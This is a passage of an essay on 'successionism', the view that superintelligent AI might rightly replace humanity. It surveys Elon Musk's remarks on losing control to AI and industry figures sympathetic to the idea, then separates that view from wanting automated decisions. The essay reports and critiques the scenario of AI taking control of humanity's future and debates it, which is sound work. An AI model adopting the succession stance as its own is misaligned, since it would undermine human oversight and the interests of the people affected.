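### Elon Musk on living beside superintelligence

Musk's position has moved between fear and acceptance. In 2014, he tweeted that he hoped humanity was not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recalls. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and then stops running. By October 2026, he was saying that humanity might count spreading superintelligence beyond Earth as a success, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026).

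In July, Elon Musk told The Economist that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. He said he couldn't stop it even if he wanted to, and added, "Let's enjoy the ride" (Nairametrics' *Elon Musk says AI could surpass all human intelligence within five years* (2026)). The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026) reports that he expects people to lose control within ten years.

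In an interview with the writer Walter Isaacson, Musk compared people's future position to that of chimpanzees, who can't give us orders. He thought a superintelligence might leave us alone, as people usually do with chimpanzees in the forest, and that a curious AI might want humanity to continue (HK01's *馬斯克料超級AI難受控*). The comparison is less comforting than he suggests, because chimpanzees are endangered by people who hunt them and clear their forests, mostly without wishing the species any harm.

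On 1 December, Musk argued for keeping people around because digital intelligence might prove fragile, while humans have shown that they can survive on Earth and so could serve as a safeguard. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026) reports that he wants both biological and digital intelligence to expand, and AI to contribute to human welfare. The safeguard argument would no longer hold if AI proved reliable, and it works only if people can still run a civilisation without AI. His wish for AI to serve human welfare is a better reason to keep people around, because it doesn't depend on their being useful.

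### Who in the industry holds the view

Few prominent people in the industry have publicly endorsed succession in their own words. Sutton, the best known of them, works at the AI company Keen Technologies, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who posts as Beff Jezos, runs a company developing more efficient computers. In November 2026, Altman, Wang and Amodei all rejected handing society over to AI.

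Many of the most striking stories are second-hand. By Musk's account, which he repeated in December, Google co-founder Larry Page called him a speciesist during a private argument about AI (虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026)). Vox reports that an unnamed researcher at a major AI company said he was "okay with" humans not surviving, because AI had learned from human writing. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, relays a guest's paraphrase of a Silicon Valley host's remark that his generation would be the last to need biological children. The host expected people to upload their minds, which is different from expecting AI to replace them.

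Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended Faggella's symposium, but they may not have agreed with him. These accounts show that some people in the industry discuss the idea sympathetically, but not how many accept it. Those who do would be hard to count. In a survey of people working on existential risk, one respondent distinguished human disempowerment from a future in which people deliberately empower a successor species, so a question about losing control could miss people who hold the successor view.

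### Why wanting fewer approvals is different

People who want a bank to automate loan approvals usually want borrowers to get quicker or fairer decisions. If borrowers did worse, the bank would have a reason to bring back its loan officers. On Shiller's view, losses to people could be acceptable if artificial minds gained enough. The two proposals therefore have different aims, even if both leave fewer decisions to humans.

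Bentham's Bulldog comes closer to the successor view by wanting AI systems to make most high-stakes decisions and digital minds to have political rights. But humanity could survive and be better off under such a government. A person could even let software make every loan decision in the country and still share the writer Erik Hoel's long-term goal that humanity remain human.

The successor view also does not require fewer approvals now. Someone who hopes AI will one day succeed humanity, but only if it is worthy, has good reason to want people to check its work closely until then.
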